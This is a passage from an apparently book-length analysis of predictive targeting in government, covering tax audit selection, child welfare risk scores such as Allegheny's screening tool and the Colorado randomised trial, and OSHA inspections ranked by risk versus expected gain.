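| Worker audited by post | £400 | −£600 | £50 | −£250 |

Auditing the landlord brings in more than auditing the trader, but an agency that ranks audits by money found would choose the trader first. The audit by post loses money, although it looks cheap and slightly profitable, because the worker reports less afterwards. Beer and colleagues found that this sometimes happens after audits by post.

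Retraining can make the mistake worse. Suppose the agency audits the landlord and the trader again three years later. The landlord is now reporting honestly, so the audit finds nothing. The trader has gone back to hiding income, so the audit finds another £3,000. A model trained on these results will learn to avoid people like the landlord, whom one audit reformed, and to keep selecting people whom audits don't change.

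In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) propose a ranking that avoids this problem. They use Pakistan's income tax returns to estimate how much money an audit of each taxpayer would recover, how it would affect later tax revenue, and what it would cost. The effect on later revenue is the hardest to estimate because it is a treatment effect and takes several years to measure.

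### Taxpayers who learn the rule

Taxpayers who have never been audited can still change what they declare if they work out how the agency chooses its audits. Suppose a Senegalese café with sales of 100 million CFA francs makes a 15% profit but declares 4%, and the algorithm flags margins below 6%. If its accountant learns the rule, the café can declare 6% and escape that flag. It then pays tax on another 2 million francs of profit but still hides 9 million, and the agency loses the low margin that pointed to evasion. Making the score transparent, which was meant to help inspectors trust it, also makes the rule easier to learn.

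*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports a similar response in Ecuador. After the tax agency told firms that their declared sales were lower than other records implied, the firms declared higher sales but also higher costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of sales. Costs were harder for the agency to check, so it collected little more tax.

These responses need not cancel out the whole benefit of targeting. *Predictive analytics and the targeting of audits* (Hashimzade, Myles and Rablen, 2016) simulated taxpayers who learn from one another how likely an audit is and how acceptable evasion is. These beliefs influence whether they work as employees or in one of two forms of self-employment. Choosing audits by predictive analytics raised significantly more revenue than choosing them at random, even though the taxpayers adapted. But all they learned about audits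 was how likely one was, which is less useful to an evader than knowing which entries on a return raise the score. The simulation also compared prediction with random selection rather than with experienced inspectors, who were harder to beat in Senegal.

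## What does a child welfare risk score measure?

Child welfare agencies cannot train a model on anything as definite as the correct tax on a return, because maltreatment is hard to prove and much of it never comes to light. The best-known model in the field therefore predicts an official decision, namely whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. That order normally follows an investigation by the agency, which uses the score to help decide which families to investigate.

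The model is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, the area around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, have used it since August 2016.

### From a phone call to a score

A case starts when somebody, such as a teacher or neighbour, reports a concern about a child. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), state law requires the county to begin an investigation within 24 hours if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect. These cases made up 17% of reports in 2015. The rest often concern problems such as a parent's drug use or homelessness, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. Between April 2010 and May 2016 its staff screened out 52% of about 116,000 such reports.

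The tool is for these discretionary cases. A call screener records the allegation and the other members of the household, checks the names against the county's data warehouse and runs the model, which produces a score from 1 to 20. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan built the first version from about 77,000 records of children named in calls between 2010 and 2014. They tested more than 800 variables and kept 112. The variables tested came from records of past child protection contact, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and mental health and addiction treatment, along with census figures on poverty by ZIP code.

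A 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes how staff use the tool's score. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects closing the report. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. Neither the investigators who visit the family nor the caseworkers who may later recommend a removal ever see the score.

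### Choosing an outcome to predict

The developers wanted to predict baseline risk, which they called latent risk. To measure it directly, they would have needed records of reported children for whom the county then took no action at all. No such records exist, so the developers had to find a substitute.

Deaths and near-deaths are the least ambiguous outcome, but they are too rare to train a model on. In almost five years, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after an earlier call. Formal findings of maltreatment have little meaning for the discretionary cases. That left further calls and foster care, and the first version used both. One model predicted whether someone would call again within two years if the county screened the child out, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the child in.

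Later versions predict only removal. The county stopped predicting further calls because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. People can call on a mere suspicion or because of a grudge. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes a New York mother who was investigated twice in two years. The agency deemed both investigations unfounded, and she blames a former boyfriend for the first and a business partner for the second. Removal is a firmer sign of danger because caseworkers must be worried enough to seek it and a judge must agree.

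### How an investigation can confirm a score

Among children named in calls between 2010 and 2014, 13% of those the county screened in entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those it screened out. The screeners may have picked out the children in more danger, or investigations may lead to removals that would not otherwise happen, while harm to children whom nobody visits can go unrecorded. The invented figures below, for 100 screened-in and 100 screened-out children, show how either explanation could produce the county's percentages.

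| | If screeners choose well | If investigations drive removals |
|---|---|---|
| Screened-in children in serious danger | 13 | 10 |
| Screened-out children in serious danger | 5 | 10 |
| Screened-in children removed | 13, all in danger | 13, of whom 9 were in danger |
| Screened-out children removed later | 5, all in danger | 5, all in danger |
| Children in danger whom nobody removes | 0 | 6 |

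In the right-hand column, screened-out children are in as much danger as the others, but an analyst who used removal as the label would conclude that they were much safer. A model trained on these records would reproduce the mistake and still appear accurate when tested on held-out cases.

The developers knew about this problem and trained the removal model only on children whom the county had screened in, so that it would not treat children as safe merely because nobody had visited them. The model therefore estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care once the county investigates, not the baseline risk that a screener needs to know. A score of 20 may mean that a child is in great danger, or that families with similar files tend to lose their children when they are investigated. Investigations can also lower the number of removals in the training data by bringing families help that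 prevents them.

Hiding the score from investigators prevents one kind of self-fulfilling prediction, because they can't seek a removal based on a high score. But the score still influences who is investigated.

### Longer files and retrained models

The first version's developers counted events in each family's history over periods of up to 548 days, so a new report or investigation can raise a family's score the next time somebody calls, even if the model stays the same. Past contact predicts removal. Of children in households with at least two reports in the previous year, 15% entered foster care within two years, compared with 9% of all children. When the model selected the same number of children by highest score, 27% entered foster care, so it does more than count contacts.

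New York City's model uses the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes, according to The Markup. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) points out that the model also counts contact that ended without a finding of abuse or neglect. Groundless reports can therefore make a family look riskier.

Los Angeles County has seen the opposite error. Its model predicts the same outcome as Allegheny's, foster care within two years, and three of its offices have tested a flag for low-risk cases. In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026) report that staff in all three offices sometimes found the flag on neglect cases that needed an investigation. Typically the family had little history with the agency, so its score was low. The model can therefore give the same score to a family the agency has never met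 and a family it has good reason to trust.

Retraining adds a second feedback loop, because the new training data include outcomes that the model's earlier use may have changed. Since May 2018, New York's Administration for Children's Services has used its model to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra review. The model is trained to predict a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months (NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, 2026). In 2025 the agency retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. For more than four of those years, reviewers were already examining the cases it ranked highest.

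Reviewers can tell investigators to interview relatives or consult clinical experts. That may uncover abuse that would have stayed hidden or prevent later abuse, and either changes the label. Only about 6% of investigations are reviewed, so the effect on the training data as a whole is probably small, but it is concentrated among the families with the highest scores. A spokesperson told The Markup that the agency had not studied how the reviews affect cases and that an experiment to find out was not feasible.

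### Checking the score against injuries

Allegheny's developers anticipated the objection that their model might predict only what the agency does. To test whether this was true, they worked with doctors at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh to link 64,371 children named in reports to the hospital's records. About a quarter had been there at least once, and caseworkers had no part in recording the reasons for their visits.

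| Reason for hospital visit | Children with a score of 1 | Children with a score of 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | 21 |
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | 17 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

This is the best evidence that the score reflects danger to children as well as the agency's habits. If high-scoring children just went to hospital more often, falls would rise as steeply as assaults. The county had probably investigated high-scoring children more often, so if investigations protect children, the table understates the difference in baseline risk.

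The table uses the highest score a child ever received, and for some children that score came after the injury. When the developers used only scores from the two years before a visit, the average was 15.0 for children with assault injuries and 12.0 for those who had fallen, a much smaller but still clear difference. People outside the family may also have committed some of the assaults.

The developers made a similar check against deaths and near-deaths. A predicted chance of removal ten percentage points higher was associated with a rise in the chance of such an event from about 0.10% to 0.15%. This evidence is weaker because it includes children whom nobody had reported until after the event. Of the 18 children whom the model could score on a call made well beforehand, half scored 15 or more.

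### When the software displayed the wrong scores

In the tool's first year, a fault caused it to show screeners incorrect scores for some calls, which let researchers test how much screeners relied on the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), whose study the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, later calculated the correct scores. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, better than the scores they were shown.

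The screeners must have been using other information that bore on the risk of removal, such as the caller's account and the family's records, which they could look up themselves. But they did not ignore the tool, since the same study found that their decisions followed the risk of removal more closely after its introduction.

Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), whose study is also in the county's summary, asked screeners to give each case two ratings from 1 to 3, one for risk and one for the severity of the threat to the child's safety. Decisions followed these ratings more closely than they followed the score. Supervisors also overrode about a quarter of the investigations that the tool classed as mandatory at the time.

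The county regards all this as evidence that staff use the tool with caution. That seems right for the early years but is less certain now. Screeners who see only "high-risk protocol" are less likely to notice an odd score, and overriding a default takes some effort. In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022), some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They didn't know which data it used, and some reran it with slightly altered details to find out.

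### The dispute over fairness

Critics of these models first object to which families are in the data. Black families in New York are reported at seven times the rate of white families and are 13 times as likely to have a child removed, according to The Markup. Gothamist's *'Deeply traumatic': Report finds NYC's child welfare agency is broken for families* (2025) covers a paper in which Legal Aid lawyers found that the city will investigate nearly half of its Black children before they turn 18. The city's model did not use race when the agency audited it, but it used a family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and, as Defector reports, the family's "financial resource management". Agencies also hold far more data on people who depend on public services than on people who can pay for private ones.

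Leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't eliminate its influence on the label, which is whether a child was removed from home. Suppose 10 of every 100 reported children in each of two groups are in serious danger, but caseworkers and judges remove 10 per 100 from one group and 15 per 100 from the other because they judge the second group's parents more harshly. A model that predicts removals accurately will predict 10% and 15%. Both predictions are calibrated, so a fairness test that checks them against actual removals will find nothing wrong. In Allegheny, adding race to the model raised its AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77. Race may make little difference to removals there, or the other variables may already carry most of the same information.

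New York's documents support part of the critics' case. The agency's internal audit concluded that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases". In a draft report from 2020, agency staff described the agency as more punitive towards Black families. The audit also found that the model predicted severe harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old.

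Other objections are to the purpose of the score, so better data would not answer them. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, which draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents in New York, argues that the system turns an investigation into continuing surveillance by converting intimate health information into scores that can affect later cases. In Allegheny, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, and some of them wanted the money to go to families instead of the score. The decisions to predict removal, set the threshold at 18 and respond with an investigation rather than an offer of help are all value judgements. The developers called the threshold "admittedly normative", and the county commissioned an ethical review before launch.

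The developers and the county reply that staff judgment without the tool is worse. Before the tool, staff screened in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But the tool itself supplied those risk levels, so treating these decisions as mistakes partly assumes that its ratings are right. Erin Dalton, who directs the county department, says in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that "the gut isn't just that good at this". The county also cites studies in which racial gaps narrowed after the tool was introduced, but these measure its effects on decisions, not whether its label is fair.

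The hospital records are a better answer to the criticism that the score measures only the agency's behaviour, since doctors' diagnoses do not depend on how caseworkers judge a parent. Checking whether the score exaggerates the danger to Black children needs a narrower test, which would compare injuries among Black and white children with the same score.

### Where the models stand in 2026

Los Angeles County has gone furthest in expanding the use of risk scores. Its model started in three offices in August 2021 and reached the last of 19 in June 2026. The model scores families after the hotline has screened them in for investigation. If a family is in the top tenth and has a child aged ten or under, the investigation gets closer supervision. Of the children in the top tenth, 57% entered foster care within two years, accounting for 41% of all the children who did.

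Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues wrongly say that the model's AUC of 0.83 means it classified 83% of test cases correctly. An AUC measures how well the scores rank children, not how often the model is right. By their other figures, roughly 14% of the children entered foster care, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 86% of the time.

Since July 2025 some offices have also used the scores to find investigations they might close without a visit. In the first five months, 378 of 2,005 investigations in three offices met the criteria, which also exclude cases with allegations of physical or sexual abuse. Sparing these families a needless investigation is a benefit, but closing a case also makes a removal less likely, so a low score may look correct in the records whether or not the child is safe. The county planned three months of monitoring from May 2026, including checks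 for later reports on these children.

New York now discloses six models for child services. One predicts which families receiving support will apply for a homeless shelter, to help decide who gets 100 housing vouchers. Families make that application themselves, and the agency uses the prediction to offer help, so the model avoids much of the trouble with predicting removals. Staff who review investigations don't see the scores from the severe-harm model, and The Markup found that the agency doesn't tell families or their lawyers when that model flags a case.

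California's state government began testing a model for hotline calls in 2016 and later abandoned it. According to The Markup, a state report concluded that the model would not make children safer and could increase racial bias. The Markup also notes 2023 reports that the US Justice Department was examining Allegheny's tool for possible civil rights violations.

Official lists are a poor guide to how many agencies use such models. In the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), no state agency reported a high-risk system. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six in use, and Johnson points out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that agencies had been running some of them for years. None concerns child welfare. The list omits Los Angeles County's model, which scores every family the county's hotline sends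 for investigation, because the law covers only state agencies.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order encouraging states to use predictive analytics in foster care, and the Administration for Children and Families held a discussion for 21 state and local agencies soon afterwards. StateScoop reported that only a handful of agencies were using such models by then. FREOPP (2026), a think tank, also argues for wider use, citing a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths in Los Angeles. That claim is about the extra supervision, not what the score measures.

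Idaho planned to introduce its own model statewide in March 2026. An Idaho official told StateScoop that the model would show workers which cases have "a really high likelihood of maltreatment in the near future". Whether that description is accurate depends on the label the developers chose.

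## Did children fare better when social workers saw the score?

Allegheny County's check against hospital records found more assault injuries among children with high scores, but it could not show whether any child was safer because a hotline worker had seen a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied what social workers did differently when they could see a score and whether it helped the children. Their study took place in a large, mostly white Colorado county, where social workers could see the scores of only a randomly chosen group of families.

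### The Colorado trial

In that county, three or four teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning to go through new reports. They read out each report, look up the family's history and decide together whether to send an investigator, which they do for about 30% of reports. Many of the families who aren't investigated never learn that anybody reported them.

Like Allegheny's tool, this one gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of being removed from home within two years. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, and it uses nothing from the new report. Workers could already look up nearly all the information it uses. A high score did not trigger an investigation by default, and investigators had no access to the tool.

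The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time a family came up, a computer randomly assigned it to a group whose scores the team could see or one whose scores stayed hidden. Families kept their assignment in later reports. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports and counts each child once, from the first report onwards. Teams wrote down a score for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could see. Grimon and Mills compared the two groups whether or not the team had looked at the scores, so their results measure the effect of offering the tool.

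They then matched the children to hospital records from across Colorado up to June 2022 and counted six types of visit associated with maltreatment: high-priority admissions, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries, and diagnoses of abuse or neglect. Their "harm index" averages the six, scaled so that each has equal weight. The count starts 30 days after the report, because an investigator who finds an untreated illness may send the child to a doctor.

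The 95% intervals in the table, calculated from the paper's results, give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely children differ.

| Outcome | Who records it | Difference when teams could see the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | Hospitals | −0.050 SD | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Injury visits per 100 children | Hospitals | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
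| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | Hospitals | −0.9 points | −1.5 to −0.3 |
| Children with any hospital visit | Hospitals | −0.5 points | −3.9 to +2.8 |
| Children reported again | The agency | −1.8 points | −5.7 to +2.1 |
| Children removed from home | The agency | +0.3 points | −1.2 to +1.7 |

Injury visits fell by 21%, from about 16 to about 13 per 100 children. The paper's abstract gives a fall of 29%, which matches an earlier analysis of only 3,431 children, but its conclusion gives the revised figure of 21%, based on all 4,681. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 44% to a rise of 2%, so the injury result alone narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, while the harm index narrowly meets it. Grimon and Mills registered the index's six types of visit before the trial but not how they would combine them, though several other ways of combining them give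 similar results.

The clearest difference was among the worst-off children. About 15 of the 2,583 children whose scores were available were in the worst 1%, compared with about 31 of the 2,098 whose scores were hidden, which is a 60% lower share. Grimon and Mills had not registered this comparison in advance, and it depends on a few dozen children.

A software error also overwrote some families' random assignments, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. The attempted repair then moved 80 other children from hidden scores to visible ones. If none of those 80 had gone to hospital for any of the six reasons, the fall in the harm index would shrink to 0.041 and lose statistical significance. That assumption is extreme, so the error probably didn't produce the result, but it shows that the result is fragile.

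### What the agency's own files would have shown

An evaluator who had only the agency's files would have found no clear benefit. New reports and removals barely changed, and one measure got worse. Investigators found an injury on 6% of the children they visited when the team could not see a score, and on 11% when it could. But hospital visits for injuries fell during the trial. Grimon and Mills think investigators found more injuries and hospital visits fell because teams with the score sent investigators to more of the children who were already hurt.

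Investigators can find an injury only if the team sends them, but hospital staff record a broken arm whether or not an investigator has visited the family. Hospital records therefore allow a fair comparison of the two groups, including children nobody investigated.

Hospital records can also be misleading, because doctors must report suspected abuse and a parent who fears the agency may keep an injured child at home. If parents had done this more often in one group, total visits would probably have differed between the groups, and they did not. Lower-priority visits didn't fall either. These checks can't rule out that parents hid only suspicious injuries, and much neglect and emotional abuse never reaches a hospital. Children who entered the trial near its end had only about three months of records, and the tool had no measurable effect on the last quarter of children to enter.

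### Better outcomes without following the score

The benefit did not come from investigating more of the high-scoring children. Teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups, and the two groups' rates were almost the same at every score. An earlier draft found that the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That finding disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow team that never opened the tool.

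One reason for the flat rate is that the law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, and rules one out if the report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. Another is that caseworkers already knew many of the high-scoring families. In the previous year, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

The teams seem to have changed which children they chose to investigate at each score. The two groups were alike at the start, so the uninvestigated children should have fared equally well in both if the teams had chosen equally well. These children's harm index was 0.06 SD lower with the tool, so the teams were apparently leaving safer children alone. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 95% interval just includes zero.

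Grimon and Mills also analysed the teams' notes. With the tool, 63% of the notes mentioned siblings or custody, up from 59%, and 69% contained words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", up from 65%. Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", or where the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Their explanation is that the score summarised a long and disorganised family history, which left the team more time to think about the new allegation and the other children in the home.

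If they are right, children did not benefit directly from the tool's accuracy at predicting removal (its AUC was 0.76), because teams did not choose families by its ranking. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that a cheaper reminder to review each child's history would have worked as well. But they found that children fared no better when a team looked for a score and the system had none, so opening the tool was probably not enough by itself.

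A rough calculation shows how effective and well targeted investigations would have to be for this explanation to hold. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reported children will be injured without an investigation, and that teams without the tool investigate 300 children, including 30 of those 100. If investigations prevent half of the injuries among those 30, 85 children are still injured. For the tool to reduce that by 21%, to 67, the teams would have to investigate about 66 of the 100 children in danger. If investigations prevent only a quarter of the injuries, even investigating all 100 would not reduce injuries by 21%. Real injury visits also include ordinary accidents, which investigations rarely prevent. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 21%, unless families also received help that the agency's records don't show.

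### Could the score have decided alone?

The trial had no group in which investigations depended on the score alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the result for such a group. They ranked the children whose scores had been hidden by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%. The invented figures below, for 100 children, show how the method works.

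| Team's actual decision | Score's decision | Children | Hospital visits on record | Visits if the score had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | 49 | 10 | 10 |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | 21 | 10 | 5 to 10 |

Where the team and the score agree, the children's outcomes are already in the records. The 21 children in the third row would lose their investigation, and Grimon and Mills assume that this would not harm them. The 21 children in the last row would gain an investigation, so Grimon and Mills subtract a benefit from each child's harm. They assume the benefit is the same for every child, try a range of sizes, and never let a child's harm fall below that of a child with no visits.

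The method deliberately favours the score. It contradicts Grimon and Mills' own view that investigations protect children, and it guarantees that the score does at least as well as teams without the tool. Even so, teams that could see the score did better than the score alone, unless an investigation lowered a child's harm index by more than 1 SD. That would be a very large benefit, since the gap between children who enter foster care and other children is about half that size. But the difference between the teams and the score was too small to be statistically reliable. The comparison also applies only to a model that did not use the new report, and one that did might do better.

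Grimon and Mills then considered a rule like Allegheny's, which makes investigation the default for the highest scores. When scores were hidden, children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate had a harm index almost 0.6 SD above average. When teams could see the scores, the index for such children was 0.1 SD above average. A mandatory investigation might therefore have protected children when scores were hidden, but would have added little when teams could see them.

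### What the trial can say about Black children

The paper's abstract reports that the tool reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. The trial recorded only 170 children (3.6%) as Black and lacked race data for 29%. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 43 percentage points higher than other children, and this gap almost disappeared among teams with the tool.

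That comparison divides the 170 children into four groups, the smallest with about 23 children, so one family of three siblings could change that group's investigation rate by 13 points. Across all scores, the tool lowered the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 points relative to other children, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 8. The analysis Grimon and Mills planned in advance uses the full 1-to-20 score instead of dividing children at the middle, and it finds no statistically significant reduction among low-scoring Black children.

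Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool at least halved the gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and better-off families. None of the four changes is statistically significant on its own. An earlier version of the paper reported strong evidence for them taken together, but they later traced that result to an error in their use of statistical software. The trial gives no sign that the tool widened these gaps, but it is too small to show that the tool narrowed them.

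### Allegheny before and after the tool

More than half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, so its data are more useful for studying race. But the county introduced the tool for everyone, so evaluators have had to compare time periods instead of randomised groups.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They fitted a trend to the monthly figures from before the tool's launch and checked whether its level or slope changed afterwards. Decisions to investigate became more accurate, though part of the gain faded. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The share of children investigated had been falling before the launch but stopped falling afterwards.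 Eleven screeners who worked in both periods were no more consistent with one another after the launch than before.

This design assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the same time, but the county made other changes then. It had required a home visit before screeners could close a report about a family with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. It also gave screeners a larger role in recommending decisions.

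The definition of accuracy is a more serious problem. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted an investigation as correct if the agency then took further action or somebody reported the child again within two months. Suppose an investigator visits a father who leaves his young son alone at night, and the father is alarmed enough to stop. The agency closes the case and nobody reports the child again, so the decision to investigate counts as a mistake. If the father had ignored the warning and a neighbour had reported the child a month later, the same decision would have counted as correct.

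*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses reports from 2010 to 2020 to study how the tool changed the gap between Black and white children. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely than reports about white children to lead to an investigation. Among reports with the same score, the gap was 6 points. The tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points and the same-score gap by 3.1. It also narrowed the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or 48%. Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, for which an investigation is the default.

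The estimates assume that the racial gap would have stayed the same without the tool, and it was fairly steady before the launch. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues got a similar result when they made a comparison with abuse reports, which the tool couldn't affect because the law always sends them for investigation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found less favourable results on race. Gains in accuracy faded faster for Black children, and the end of the decline in investigations affected Black children more than white children. Their study used a shorter period and projected each group's own trend forward, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

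Two of the three researchers on the later study, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have a stake in its result. Rittenhouse and colleagues disclosed in a 2023 draft that the county had contracted the two to build the tool and that both still worked with the county, although it had not commissioned the analysis. The Colorado trial isn't fully independent either, because Vaithianathan's research centre built that tool and carried out the randomisation, though Grimon and Mills did the analysis.

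The 2023 draft said it did not address whether the tool had improved welfare. The 2026 version concludes that welfare improved for both Black and white children, because the tool reduced two types of error: failing to investigate a child who is later removed from home, and investigating a child who is not later removed. But the tool can reduce the first error without making anybody safer, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal. The estimates of racial gaps in investigations don't have this problem, because they measure the county's own decisions.

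### How staff use the scores elsewhere

An early randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) tested whether a similar tool changed decisions to investigate. According to Grimon and Mills, the researchers randomised teams by day, so a family could change groups with each new report. With even odds, only one in eight families reported three times would never have had a score shown. Such a trial can measure how a score affects a single decision, but any long-term effect on children would be diluted because most families in both groups would eventually have had a visible score.

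*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This fits the evidence from Allegheny, where the largest changes came at the top of the scale. In both places, staff used the scores selectively. The findings differ on what happens to high-scoring families, possibly because Allegheny has a default for them and the Colorado county did not.

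Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, describe a second large randomised trial, which found a stronger response for the highest-risk children. It covered 4,752 maltreatment reports over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children with the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. New reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

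The Northampton and Colorado trials both support giving staff the score, but for different reasons. In Colorado, removals and the investigation rate for high-scoring children did not change, while in Northampton, supervisors responded to high scores with more foster care and services. If the Northampton model predicts removal, as the other two do, those extra placements would also make its predictions look more accurate.

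The fall in new reports is encouraging because teachers, neighbours and doctors make them, not the agency, but it is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care has left the home that people were reporting, so new reports about that home could fall even if the child was never in serious danger there. Services could increase reports by bringing more professionals into contact with the family. Hospital records for the same children would help show whether they were safer.

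## Should the state target the highest risk or the greatest gain?

Children in the Colorado trial fared better when teams saw the risk scores, even though those teams investigated no more high-scoring children than teams without the scores. That would make sense if the teams were choosing cases where a visit could help. Most agencies instead work down from the highest score, which prevents the most harm only if the action helps the highest-risk cases most.

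### Two rankings

Let Y be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't, let Y(1) and Y(0) be the outcomes with and without the agency's action, and let x be what the agency knows about a case. A risk ranking orders cases by baseline risk, E[Y(0) | x]. A gain ranking orders them by how much the action is expected to lower that risk, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x]. Liu and colleagues explain that an agency that can act on only a fixed number of cases prevents the most harm by choosing those with the largest expected gain.

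If the action cuts everybody's risk by the same proportion, each person's gain is proportional to their risk. Ranking people by risk or by gain then gives the same order, so the agency only needs to predict risk. The two rankings can differ when the people at highest risk respond least. Suppose a city can give rent grants to 100 tenants and has three groups of 100 to choose from.

| Tenants | Evictions without grants | Prevented if a grant halves everyone's risk | Prevented if a grant is too small to clear the largest debts |
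|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Medium risk | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Low risk | 20 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, giving the grants to the high-risk group is the worst choice. A lottery would prevent about 13 evictions, more than twice as many as the risk ranking.

Risk is also enough if the action nearly always works. Liu and colleagues give the example of Los Angeles County, where researchers predicted who would become homeless so that the county could offer those people cash. If the cash almost always keeps people housed, each person's gain nearly equals their risk. But an agency can't know that its action works this well, or that it helps everyone in proportion to their risk, until somebody measures the effect.

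### Workplace safety inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme chose workplaces by their past injury rates. Each year it put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't inspect a whole list, software randomly selected which workplaces to inspect.

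Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, treated these draws from 2001 to 2010 as a trial. They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker off work for at least a day) over five years, a 9% reduction.

The direct comparison behind that figure found a smaller effect. Being drawn for inspection lowered serious injuries by just under 4%. But about a fifth of the workplaces drawn still hadn't been inspected four years later, while 28% of the others had, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, was more cautious. Its *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* uses the analysis the researchers registered in advance, which found a 3% fall over four years that narrowly missed statistical significance.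 It calls the evidence "highly suggestive" but not yet strong.

Employers report workplace injuries themselves, so an inspection could also change what they record. Some might keep better records afterwards, and others might hide injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis without workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, and the estimated effect was slightly larger.

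They then built one model to predict a workplace's injuries without an inspection and another to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by ranking workplaces by gain, and nearly as many by ranking them by risk. Either ranking would have produced up to $850 million in social value over the decade. The exact multiple is uncertain, and the 2019 draft estimated that the gain ranking would have prevented more than twice as many injuries.

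For the 2007 to 2010 lists, the risk ranking did slightly better, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Being drawn for inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 serious injuries a year at the workplaces the risk ranking would have chosen, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those the gain ranking would have chosen. Both are several times the average of about 0.18 for all workplaces in the 2001 to 2010 draws.

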